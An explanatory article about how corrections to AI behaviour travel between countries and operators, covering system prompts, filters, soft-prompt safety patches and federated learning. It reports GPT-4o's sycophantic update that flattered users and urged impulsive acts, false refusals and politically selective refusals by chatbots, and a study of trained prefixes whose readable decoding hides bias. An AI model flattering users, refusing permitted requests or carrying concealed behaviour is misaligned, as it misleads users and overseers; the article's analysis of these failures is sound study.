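# How a correction to an AI system's behaviour spreads between countries and organisations with different rules

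## What a behaviour fix is and what can differ where it is sent

Companies usually keep changing an AI system after they release it. A *behaviour fix*, or "fix", is a deliberate change to what the system does in response to a failure or complaint, such as a journalist finding a dangerous answer or a regulator writing a letter. The same system often runs in many places. A chatbot that gave a bad answer in Ohio may also answer people in Kenya and Japan, and hospitals or ministries may run their own copies. Each running instance, with its own operator, users and applicable law, is a *deployment*. A fix that suits the deployment where the problem arose may suit all the others, suit only some of them, or be an imposition.

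Many of these systems are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model first learns from a very large body of text. Its developer then trains it further on examples and ratings to shape how it answers, which is called post-training. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

### From complaint to release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an unusually full timetable of one fix in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing an update to its model GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they had decided to act. Late that night they changed the system prompt,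 the operator's standing instructions to the model, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before launch, the update's test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it, so the rule had little effect. The longer-term part of the fix was therefore to require sycophancy tests for later versions.

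Most fixes follow a more routine version of this path. The position paper *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a system logs failures, the failures go into a ticket queue, and a team ranks them, retrains the model and releases it again. It argues that patching one failure at a time keeps a system on track in the short term but makes it steadily more complex. Anyone who receives such a system from elsewhere also receives the accumulated patches, including those made in response to other people's complaints.

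### The forms a fix can take

A developer can put the same correction into a written rule, a system prompt, an output filter, new training data or the weights. That choice largely determines whether anyone can limit the fix to one country, see what it does, or undo it.

| Form | Limiting it to one country | Inspecting it | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule (a policy for staff and trainers) | Easy: the rule names the country | Easy, if the company publishes it | Easy on paper; models trained under the rule keep their behaviour |
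| System prompt | Easy, if the operator keeps one prompt per country | Easy for the operator; users seldom see it | Easy: edit the text |
| Output filter (separate software that checks answers and blocks some) | Easy: the filter checks the user's location | Easy for a list of banned words; a filter that is itself a trained model needs testing | Easy: switch it off |
| New training data (examples of the wanted answers) | Hard, unless the country trains its own copy | Easy to read, hard to predict what a model will learn from it | Hard: remove the examples and train again |
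| Changed weights | Hard: the country needs a separate copy of the model | Only by testing the model's answers | Restore an earlier version, and lose whatever else changed with it |

*Geoblocking* means switching off a function or hiding content for users in particular countries. It is easy to combine with prompts and filters, because both sit outside the model and the operator can choose which to apply to each request. It is only as reliable as the operator's knowledge of the user's location, which people can disguise by routing their connection through another country.

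The most important distinction in the table is whether a fix sits outside or inside the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, disputes the popular view that safety training is a detachable layer over a neutral core. Operators can sometimes add or remove an external filter without retraining, but post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A fix made there can therefore also shift the model's style, coverage of a subject and readiness to refuse. Anyone who copies the weights copies the fix and any side effects, as happened with the Chinese political restrictions partly built into DeepSeek-R1's weights.

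Prompts have their own weakness. The systems engineer Andrikopoulos (2026) points out in the essay *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* that a language model usually follows instructions but is not certain to. That may be good enough for a correction to tone, but it is plainly not enough when the correction is meant to prevent a lethal dose. Andrikopoulos also wants every stored correction to carry a version number and a record of its origin, and wants someone to retire stale ones. The essay describes a safeguard that silently became the harm it was meant to prevent.

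A developer might avoid separate copies by training one model to behave differently in each country, but trained behaviour does not reliably stay within the setting it was trained for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The cause was a reward for playful language that OpenAI had applied only when training the model to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. A rule meant only for users in one country could spread to users elsewhere in the same way, though the investigation did not test this.

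The repair required several changes. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so staff added a stopgap instruction to the prompt for Codex, the company's coding tool. They also published a command that let users remove the instruction.

### One chatbot, three countries

An invented example helps separate what a fix contains from the form it takes. A company in Country A runs a health chatbot in Countries A, B and C. The company receives three complaints, all from Country A.

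A nurse reports that the chatbot told a parent to give a small child 1,500 milligrams of a painkiller when the right dose was 150. The company corrects the figure. Next, the medicines regulator objects that the chatbot tells people how to take a drug that requires a prescription under A's law, and the company withholds those instructions. B has the same law, but in C any pharmacy sells the drug over the counter. Finally, a parents' group protests that the chatbot advises fifteen-year-olds on contraception, and the company withholds that advice from teenagers. School nurses in B give the same advice as part of their job.

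The dose correction is right everywhere, since an overdose poisons a child in both A and C. The prescription fix is right where the law applies, but in C it produces a *false refusal*, in which the chatbot refuses a request it should have answered. The contraception fix is a *local value judgement*, a choice about what is acceptable that people elsewhere could reasonably reject and that no laboratory result would settle.

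Four things can differ at the receiving end: norms, law, data and language.

Norms on this subject differ a great deal between countries. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports surveys in 25 countries. In Sweden, 1% of adults called using contraceptives morally unacceptable, compared with 8% in the United States, 28% in Kenya and 48% in India. The question was about contraceptives in general, and answers about teenagers might well have differed more. Even in India, which had the highest figure of the 25, less than half of adults disapproved, so a fix that claims to follow "the country's values" still takes one side of a disagreement within the country.

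Legal requirements can delay the release of a whole product in some countries. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to its first users in January 2026, only people outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were eligible, according to its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health* that the company confirmed Britain and the EU would have to wait for additional compliance measures. OpenAI relaunched the feature in July 2026 for American users only.

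A legal restriction can also affect people in places where the law behind it does not apply. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WCBI, reports that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. That contrast alone does not establish whether a deliberate fix, the training text or something else caused the refusals. Whatever the cause, refusing also denies the pamphlet to people in countries where it is legal.

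Differences in data can make even the dose correction wrong. The right amount in milligrams per kilogram of body weight is the same in all three countries, but parents measure syrup in millilitres. If C's pharmacies sell the syrup at twice the strength, a corrected answer in millilitres doubles the child's dose, so the answer for C must be based on C's product list. Language causes a similar problem for the prescription fix. A filter that searches for the drug's English name will miss a brand name in B's language, and may block a harmless word that resembles the English name.

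Companies seldom sort their fixes this neatly. Suppose the company responds to complaints by adding one line to the system prompt, telling the model to follow Country A's national medicines handbook for users under 18. The handbook gives the correct doses, but it also lists which drugs need a prescription in A and instructs doctors there not to discuss contraception with minors unless a parent agrees. The line therefore brings a fact, a law and a value judgement into B and C, though an engineer who reads it quickly will see only a sensible safety measure.

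The GPT-4o case had the same mixture. A model that eggs on a distressed person does harm in any country, but how warmly it should praise a mediocre business plan depends on local manners. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, across every culture, "a single default can't capture every preference". It still reversed the whole update, because the same weights produced both the warmth and the harmful encouragement.

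### Who can refuse a fix

A *local veto* is the power of a receiving government, operator or user to refuse, delay, alter or reverse a fix made elsewhere. The three have different tools for doing so and often want different things.

A government acts through law or the threat of it. Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* explains that authorities and courts can ask the company to restrict material on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and that Meta reviews each request. The result therefore depends on how far the company complies, which depends partly on the consequences of refusing.

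An operator, such as a hospital that rents a model and builds its own service on it, can veto a fix only as far as its contract and software allow. Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models through its cloud service, lets customers on standard deployments opt out of automatic upgrades, but their deployments stop working when Microsoft retires the old version. Customers who stay with automatic upgrades get at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. The veto of an operator that rents its model is therefore mostly a right to delay. An operator that downloads a model with *open weights*, meaning parameters that the developer has published for anyone to run or alter, can keep the old version, including its errors, for as long as it likes.

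Users usually have the least power, and "the user" may be two people. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page for the relaunched feature, says that a parent can turn the feature off for a linked teenager's account. The teenager can see the setting but cannot change it, and turning the feature off deletes the account's synced health data. In the invented example, a parent in B might welcome the contraception fix while the fifteen-year-old, the school nurse and B's health ministry oppose it. The company operating the chatbot in B might accept the fix anyway, because one version costs less to test than two.

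The conflict is sharpest when one body holds two of the roles. The US government launched a chatbot on its site America.gov on 29 September 2026. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted the president's false claim that he won the 2020 election, then stopped addressing certain political questions, though it still corrected some of his other claims. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered, which the report did not confirm. Because the government was also the operator, a citizen who preferred the earlier answers had no separate operator to turn to.

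### Four choices

Whoever makes a fix can apply it everywhere, apply it where required, offer it for adoption or keep it local.

The dose correction should apply everywhere. A veto over it would protect no one, though an operator may reasonably ask for a day to check that the update breaks nothing else. The prescription fix should apply only where the law requires it, in A and B. Meta handles many government requests this way. One of Meta's *Case studies* describes a demand concerning 100 pages and profiles in Vietnam, where Meta faced possible penalties and limits on its services if it did not comply. Meta found that the material broke none of its own rules. It temporarily hid 23 of the pages and profiles from users in Vietnam, told the owners, and left the other 77 alone.

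The realistic options for the contraception fix are to keep it in A or offer it to B and C, whose operators or health authorities could accept it, change the age limit or reject it. Such an offer is honest only if the recipient can see what the fix contains and can refuse it without losing something else.

Medical device regulators already ask manufacturers to set out part of this in advance. In December 2024 the FDA, the American agency that oversees medicines and medical devices, issued guidance for manufacturers who want approval for changes to AI-enabled devices before making them. The guidance recommends that they state whether each change will be "global", the same on every device on the market, or "local", varying with the clinic or the patient, and describe the conditions that justify a local change. The version reissued in August 2025 keeps the distinction, as the law firm Ballard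 Spahr (2025) notes. The guidance is not binding, and it covers how a change varies between devices, not who at the receiving end should decide about a value judgement.

The form of the fix can prevent anyone from making that decision. If the company trains all three corrections into one new set of weights, B and C can no longer choose among them. They can either accept A's contraception rule along with the correct dose, or stay on the old version, which still makes the tenfold error, until the company retires it.

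## A safety patch sent to customers' copies of a language model

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research, proposes sending a correction to a language model as a small separate file, much as software firms send out security patches between major releases. The patch is meant for customers who run their own copies of a vendor's model that turns out to produce abuse, stereotypes or dangerous instructions. Vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year. The patch takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters. Once a customer attaches the patch, the old model answers more like a safer one.

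### How the vendor makes the patch

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers, its embedding. The patch is a matrix $P$ with $\ell$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row acts as an extra embedding, and the customer's software places these rows before the embeddings of the user's request. If $E_x$ is the matrix of embeddings for a request $x$, the model receives $[P; E_x]$ instead of $E_x$. It processes the rows of $P$ as it would token embeddings, although they need not match any actual token.

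The group used 50 rows. Embeddings in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model, are 4,096 numbers long, so the patch contains 204,800 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameter count. Training adjusts only these numbers and leaves the model's own parameters, $\theta$, frozen, so detaching the patch restores the old model exactly.

Call the released model $M$ and the patched one $M^+$. The vendor also picks a reference model, $M'$, whose answers it considers safer. Ideally, training would find the patch that brings the predictions of $M^+$ as close as possible to those of $M'$:

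$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{M'}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_M(\cdot \mid [P; x])\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of sample requests, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, and $\arg\min$ picks the $P$ with the lowest average. The symbol $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for the probabilities that a model gives to every possible next token after $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, $p$, lies from another, $q$:

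$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$. It is zero when the two sets agree, and large when the patched model assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the reference model, such as the first word of a refusal.

Calculating this requires the reference model's probabilities, but a vendor that accesses $M'$ through another company's online service may receive only its text output. The group therefore approximates the objective in two stages that need only text.

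The first is supervised fine-tuning. The reference model writes an answer $y^*$ to each request, and training adjusts $P$ to make $M$ more likely to write the same answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(P) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^*) \in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_M\big(y^*_t \mid [P; x],\, y^*_{<t}\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, the quantity that training lowers. $T$ is the length of the answer, $y^*_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is everything before that token.

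The next step, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the preferred answer $y_w$ taken from the reference model and the rejected answer $y_l$ from the original.

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(P) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta r)\right], \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_{M^+}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_M(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{M^+}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_M(y_l \mid x)}$$

The quantity $r$ is positive when the patch has raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the setting $\beta$ scales $r$. The main tests used a $\beta$ of 0.1. Raising it to 0.3 roughly halved toxicity but made the text less fluent.

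The patch needed both stages. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model wrote fluently but remained almost as toxic as before, and it favoured the safer answer in about half of the pairs, no better than chance. Preference optimisation without prior fine-tuning reduced toxicity but made the writing worse.

Two filters remove uninformative pairs. With $S(y)$ as a risk score for answer $y$, the vendor keeps a pair only if

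$$|S(y_l) - S(y_w)| > \tau_{\mathrm{margin}} \quad\text{and}\quad S(y_w) < \tau_{\mathrm{winner}}$$

The margin $\tau_{\mathrm{margin}}$ ensures that the answers differ clearly, and the threshold $\tau_{\mathrm{winner}}$ ensures that the preferred answer is acceptable in itself, not merely less bad. For toxicity, the group set them at 0.3 and 0.5 and took the scores from Perspective, a Google tool that rates text from 0 to 1. For harmful requests, it used Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier, and kept pairs in which the reference answer was classified as safe and the original as unsafe. No person compares the answers. The reference model's answer is always treated as the preferred one, and a classifier's output determines whether the pair is kept.

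### Scores before and after

The group tested three kinds of failure, each on three models, and compared the patch with a short written instruction such as "Generate safe responses." For toxicity, each model completed 120 sentence openings 25 times each. The openings came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that tends to draw out abuse. The gender test counted sentences containing words such as "he" or "her". For harmful requests, the group first trained the models on ordinary instructions to make them more compliant, then gave them 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of dangerous questions.

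| Failure measured (%) | Model | Unpatched | Written instruction | Patched | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one toxic completion | Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| | Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Sentences with a gendered word | Llama-2-7B | 29 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 31 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | Vicuna-13B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
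| Harmful requests answered | Gemma-2-9B | 68.0 | 40.3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |

The patch easily beat the written instruction. On two models it produced less toxicity than the reference model, probably because training used the least toxic of 25 reference answers to each prompt. It also worked on AttaQ, a set of hostile prompts absent from training, where the toxic share for Llama-2-7B fell from 84.2% to 5.8%. The size of the effect is less certain, because a later experiment used the same model, benchmark and number of completions as the earlier 12.5% result, but its toxicity patch still left 43% of prompts with a toxic completion.

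Fluency fell somewhat. The group measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for another language model to predict. Perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.9 for Llama-2-7B and from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama-3-8B.

The patch mostly taught the model to avoid gendered words, so the gender results look better in the table than in the sample answers. Asked to continue a sentence about a friend who likes grey, the patched Vicuna-7B did not mention the colour and described someone "very social and outgoing". It used the same words for a friend who likes collecting. The score counts this as complete success because it treats every gendered word as bias, even "she" for a woman. A second measure was the gap between the probabilities of female and male words before the model wrote anything. For Vicuna-13B, the patch barely reduced this gap, from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference model's was 0.14.

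On harmful requests, the patched models also resisted three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a refusal) that had succeeded every time on the unpatched models. But a model that refuses everything would get the same perfect score. Arif and colleagues trained this patch on harmful requests paired with refusals, and did not test whether it also made the models refuse harmless requests. A pharmacy customer would need to know whether the patched model still answers an ordinary question about a dangerous drug. *PatchBench* (2026) sets up a similar test for a different repair method, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs. The test checks whether the repair covers reworded or translated versions of a harmful prompt, and whether the model still answers harmless prompts that resemble it.

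The group checked general ability only for the toxicity patches, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya-23-8B's score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and in a separate breakdown its score on world religions fell from 76.6% to 65.5%. Aya-23 is the multilingual model of the three, so the model that lost the most is the one many customers abroad would have most reason to choose. That may be coincidence, since the test included only one multilingual model.

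### Accepting a fix that nobody can read

A customer that runs its own copy of the model can leave the patch off, remove it later or attach it for only some users, even if it wants an unsafe model. If the vendor hosts the model, the vendor makes these choices.

A customer has to know what the patch does to use the veto sensibly, but $P$ is only rows of decimals. Replacing each row with the word whose embedding lies nearest can give a badly misleading reading, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained prefixes for five text-sorting tasks while forcing each prefix's nearest words to spell out one of 62 irrelevant texts, including instructions for other tasks. The words typically matched the chosen text almost perfectly, and accuracy fell by about 2% or less on average. They describe a vendor that sells a prefix for ranking job applicants and reassures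 customers with a harmless reading, while the prefix disadvantages a minority.

The deception can be unintentional. Arif and colleagues get better results when they start $P$ from the embeddings of a sentence, such as "You are a helpful assistant. Generate safe responses." In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined prefixes for six models and found that after training, 84% to 100% of the rows were still nearer to their starting word than to any other, even though in five of the models the rows had moved far from it. A customer who decoded a safety patch by finding the word nearest each row might therefore read back the reassuring sentence, whatever training had added.

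Forcing the words to make sense has not worked well either. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model's automatically written prompts for resembling natural English. Accuracy at judging film reviews fell from 81% to 71%, and the resulting prompt still made no sense: "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely".

Translation by another model is more promising. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to turn prefixes into fluent instructions. Used as prompts, the instructions kept about 32% of the prefixes' performance. They describe the task a prefix performs but not how it performs it, which is where a bias would be. An older method is closer to what a wary customer needs. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations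 of Continuous Prompts*, extracted biased features from prefixes and found that these features were associated with biased predictions.

For now, the most practical check is to run the same questions with the patch on and off. Nothing else in the model changes, so any consistent difference comes from the patch, which is an advantage over receiving a whole new version. But the check only covers what the customer thinks to ask about. The vendor could help by disclosing the training material. The toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B used 1,079 examples, few enough for one person to read. The design doesn't require a vendor to disclose them, or even to name the reference model.

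The model whose answers are used to make the patch need not come from the same company as the customer's model. In a run with five completions per prompt, Arif and colleagues patched Llama-2-7B using answers from a detoxified version of the same model, and 18.3% of prompts still produced a toxic completion. That fell to 8.3% with answers from a safer Aya-23 and 5.0% with answers from Llama-3. They present this as a convenience for vendors that have old models to support. It also means that a customer can receive another developer's judgements without knowing it.

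Suppose the company with the health chatbot uses a reference model trained for Country A. The patch would then carry Country A's contraception rule along with the correct dose, just as a new set of weights would. The filters would not help, because a polite refusal scores as safe. The published tests could not reveal the problem either, because they measured how close the patched model came to the vendor's idea of safety, and nobody checked whether recipients with other norms shared that idea.

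### Accepting one patch and refusing another

Separate patches for separate rules would let a customer choose which corrections to apply, provided that the patches work together. In tests on Llama-2-7B, they mostly did not. Averaging the numbers of a toxicity patch and a gender patch, much as federated learning averages updates from many sites, brought the toxic share back to 100%. Freezing the toxicity patch and training a gender patch for use alongside it left the share at 83%. The best method trained a single patch on toxicity and then on gender, with some toxicity examples mixed back in, so a customer could not take one correction without the other. It left the share at 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity patch alone.

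*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule its own small set of learned embeddings, which an operator can switch on according to a user's age or region. It also trains the model to keep its original predictions on harmless requests, to reduce false refusals. With one rule active, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of the requests it was meant to refuse and 4.3% of those it should have answered. With four active, the figures were 100% and 1.8%. The rules covered addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, so the tests showed that an operator can switch refusals on and off by topic, but they didn't show that the rules match any country's law.

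This worked because the group trained the rules in combination. When it trained them separately, correct refusals fell to about half with two rules active and a third with three, as one rule overrode the others. A single vendor can therefore let customers choose among rules it has trained together, but a customer who combines patches from several vendors can be less sure that they will all work. Zhang and colleagues successfully combined separately trained prefixes by putting unrelated text in front of each one during half of its training. But those prefixes taught mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following, which seldom require opposite answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues also warn that attaching one or more prefixes may make even a frozen model unsafe.

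Many customers also train their copies further on their own data, and Arif and colleagues did not test such copies. *TRACE* (2026) and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) patch them by changing the weights instead of the input, using one reusable patch for each base model or model family. The training examples in *TRACE* pair every harmful request with the same English apology.

None of these experiments combined patches whose makers disagree. A vendor in Country A might send a patch that makes the chatbot refuse teenagers' questions about contraception, while Country B's health ministry sends one that makes it answer them. An operator in Country B who attached both could not predict from the files how the chatbot would respond, and the result might depend on which patch they attached first.

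## Federated learning: combining updates from sites that disagree

Federated learning combines participants' corrections before anyone receives them, so participants have less choice than a customer who can decline a safety patch that arrives as a separate file. Each site, such as a hospital or a phone, trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. A server merges the changes into one new version for everybody. The usual method is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

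### How federated averaging works

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server sends the current weights, $w^{(t)}$, to the sites taking part. Site $i$ trains its copy for several steps on its own $n_i$ examples and returns the altered weights, $w_i^{(t+1)}$. The server averages what it receives, counting each site in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w^{(t+1)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_i^{(t+1)}, \qquad n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i$$

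It then sends out the result, and the next round begins.

Suppose that clinics in Countries A and B train the health chatbot together in this way. Reduce the model to one number, $w$, for how firmly it withholds contraception advice from teenagers. At 1 it always withholds the advice, as Site A wants, and at −1 it always gives it, as Site B wants. Each site's loss is its squared distance from what it wants:

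$$L_A(w) = (w-1)^2, \qquad L_B(w) = (w+1)^2$$

Suppose site A has 80% of the examples and local training moves each copy halfway to its site's optimum. Training starts at $w = 0$, where both losses are 1. In the first round A returns 0.5 and B returns −0.5, so the server computes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3. In the next round A returns 0.65 and B returns −0.35, which gives a weighted average of 0.45. Each further round halves the remaining distance to 0.6, where the two sites' weighted updates cancel out.

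At 0.6, A's loss has fallen from 1 to 0.16 and B's has risen from 1 to 2.56. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64, down from 1. An operator who watches only that average will conclude that the training worked, although B's clinics now have a chatbot that suits them less than the original did. The weights also don't reflect any judgement about who should decide. A may have more examples only because its clinics record more conversations.

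B can undo some of the damage by training its own copy further. It will probably want to stay fairly close to the shared value, because in a real model the shared weights also hold what other sites have taught it about other subjects. B therefore adds a penalty for moving away, and minimises

$$(w+1)^2 + \lambda\,(w-0.6)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, B settles at −0.2, where its own loss is 0.64. That is much lower than 2.56, but with no penalty B would reach −1 and a loss of zero. If $\lambda$ is above 5/3, B does worse than it did before it joined, so it matters whether B or the server's operator sets the penalty.

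### Different data and different aims

Averaging leaves B worse off because the two sites want different behaviour from the model. When sites want the same behaviour but have different examples of it, or too few, averaging often helps all of them.

To see why, suppose that both sites are estimating the same correct value, and that each example shows it with a random error of standard deviation 1. A has 80 examples and B has 20. Working alone, A's expected squared error is 1/80, or 0.0125, and B's is 1/20, or 0.05. Averaging over all 100 examples lowers both to 0.01, a much larger improvement for B than for A.

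Now suppose the correct values for the two sites differ by $d$. The shared estimate is then off by $0.8d$ for B, on top of the random error, so sharing helps B only if $0.64d^2 + 0.01 < 0.05$, or $d < 0.25$. The limit is the same for A. It falls as the sites collect more data, because more data reduces the random error but not the disagreement. Two clinics with a few dozen records each can therefore sensibly overlook a small difference in medical practice, but two national health services, with far more records, should not overlook the same difference.

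Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, found that sites that differed mainly in their data benefited from sharing reward models, which score a chatbot's answers according to what people prefer and so steer its further training. In the February version of the paper, one site had medical images, another had pictures containing text, and the third had pictures that called for detailed description. When all three used the same type of reward model, the models could be averaged. An AI judge scored the chatbot trained with the averaged model higher than one trained with any single site's model, by 8.25 to 8.00 on medicine, 9.05 to 8.69 on text and 8.08 to 8.00 on description. The averaged model also beat one trained on all three sites' data in one place.

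Sharing a model does not always help, even when nobody disagrees about values. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020), Tao Yu, Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov found that on tasks such as predicting the next word someone will type, many participants received a shared model that was less accurate on their own data than one they could have trained alone. Adding noise to protect privacy, or using methods that limit the influence of unusual updates, made this worse for many of them. When participants trained the shared model further on their own data, all of them benefited, including those whose own models had been better than the shared one.

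*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme conflict over aims. Some sites held only comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer, and the rest held only those in which people had chosen the less harmful one. The researchers used the results to train a small chatbot, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a fixed comparison model. With one shared reward model and ten sites, eight of them favouring helpfulness, the chatbot won 51% of comparisons on helpfulness and 70% on harmlessness. When only the mix of sites changed, so that eight favoured harmlessness, it won 44% and 78%, although nobody's preferences had changed.

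### One shared model or several

One remedy is to group sites with similar preferences and train one model per group. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, tested whether this works better than giving every site the same model to fine-tune (train further) on its own data. The models were reward models with about half a billion parameters, and Kim measured how often they correctly predicted which of two answers a site would prefer.

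The first test used 34 real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, with each person acting as a site. The second used 40 simulated sites in four equal groups. For example, one group liked simple explanations and jokes, while another liked PhD-level explanations without jokes. Training lasted 200 rounds, with five sites taking part in each.

On the simulated data, the single shared model at first did about as well as chance overall. It was right more than 60% of the time for two groups and less than 40% of the time for the other two, which were the groups that disliked jokes. Those groups made up half the sites, but the model still favoured the other half. Separate models did better at this stage, especially when Kim allowed four clusters and the method recovered the four true groups.

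After about ten steps of local fine-tuning, the single model overtook the clustered ones in all four groups. With the real annotators, it was ahead from the start. It also came out ahead when Kim fixed the clusters in advance using the true groups, and when the groups were uneven in size. A plausible reason is that people who like jokes and people who hate them both need a model that can recognise a joke, and reversing its rating takes little training. Clustering the sites leaves each model with fewer examples from which to learn that shared skill.

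This helps a site that can fine-tune, but each simulated site had about 1,200 comparisons of its own to train on, and a small clinic may have neither that much data nor anyone to run the training. Such a clinic would be better off in a cluster, if the server assigns it to the right one. With three clusters instead of four, the method merged groups with different preferences. Kim tested preferences about style and did not train chatbots with the resulting reward models, so the experiment does not show whether a few fine-tuning steps would reverse a refusal to discuss contraception.

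### Giving badly served countries more weight

When sites have to use the same model and cannot adjust it, the server can change how much each site counts. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) tested this with countries as the sites, using 2,554 questions from international opinion surveys. A central model answers a question, for example by ranking the options from most to least popular. Each country scores the answer by how closely it matches opinion there, and the server combines the scores into one reward for training the model.

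The simplest ways to combine them are to take the average or to use only the lowest score. APPA instead keeps a running average of each country's past scores, $h_g$, and gives country $g$ the weight

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((1-h_k)/T\big)}, \qquad T = 0.1$$

If two countries score 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are about 12% and 88%. The server puts these weights into a formula that works much like a weighted average, and goes back to a plain average once the scores are nearly equal.

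Before this stage, the group trained each model on the most common answer across all countries. The table shows scores for ranking the options, where 1 is a perfect match. "Lowest" is the score for the country where the model did worst.

| Model | Score | Original model | After training on the most common answer | Plain average | Lowest score only | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Mean | 0.461 | 0.339 | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.511 |
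| | Lowest | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mean | 0.363 | 0.461 | 0.526 | 0.451 | 0.536 |
| | Lowest | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mean | 0.326 | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.422 | 0.442 |
| | Lowest | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

The pattern in the two-site example is clearest for Llama, where plain averaging raised the mean score from 0.461 to 0.526 but reduced the lowest score from 0.450 to 0.417. For Gemma, the whole process with plain averaging raised the mean slightly, from the original model's 0.461 to 0.469, but reduced the lowest score from 0.434 to 0.359. APPA did best on both measures for all three models.

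Plain averaging did much less harm when the model had to estimate what share of people would choose each option. Gemma's lowest score on that task rose from 0.672 in the original model to 0.812 with averaging and 0.843 with APPA. Percentages can reflect a divided public, but a rule about whether to answer a fifteen-year-old is more like a ranking, which has to put one option first.

The countries' scores came from a model that predicted their opinions, because no country had complete answers to the survey questions. A high score therefore means agreement with the predicted opinion of Nigeria or Germany, and does not reflect the views of people there who disagree with the majority. The method also depends on honest scoring, since a country that scored every answer too low would be given more weight.

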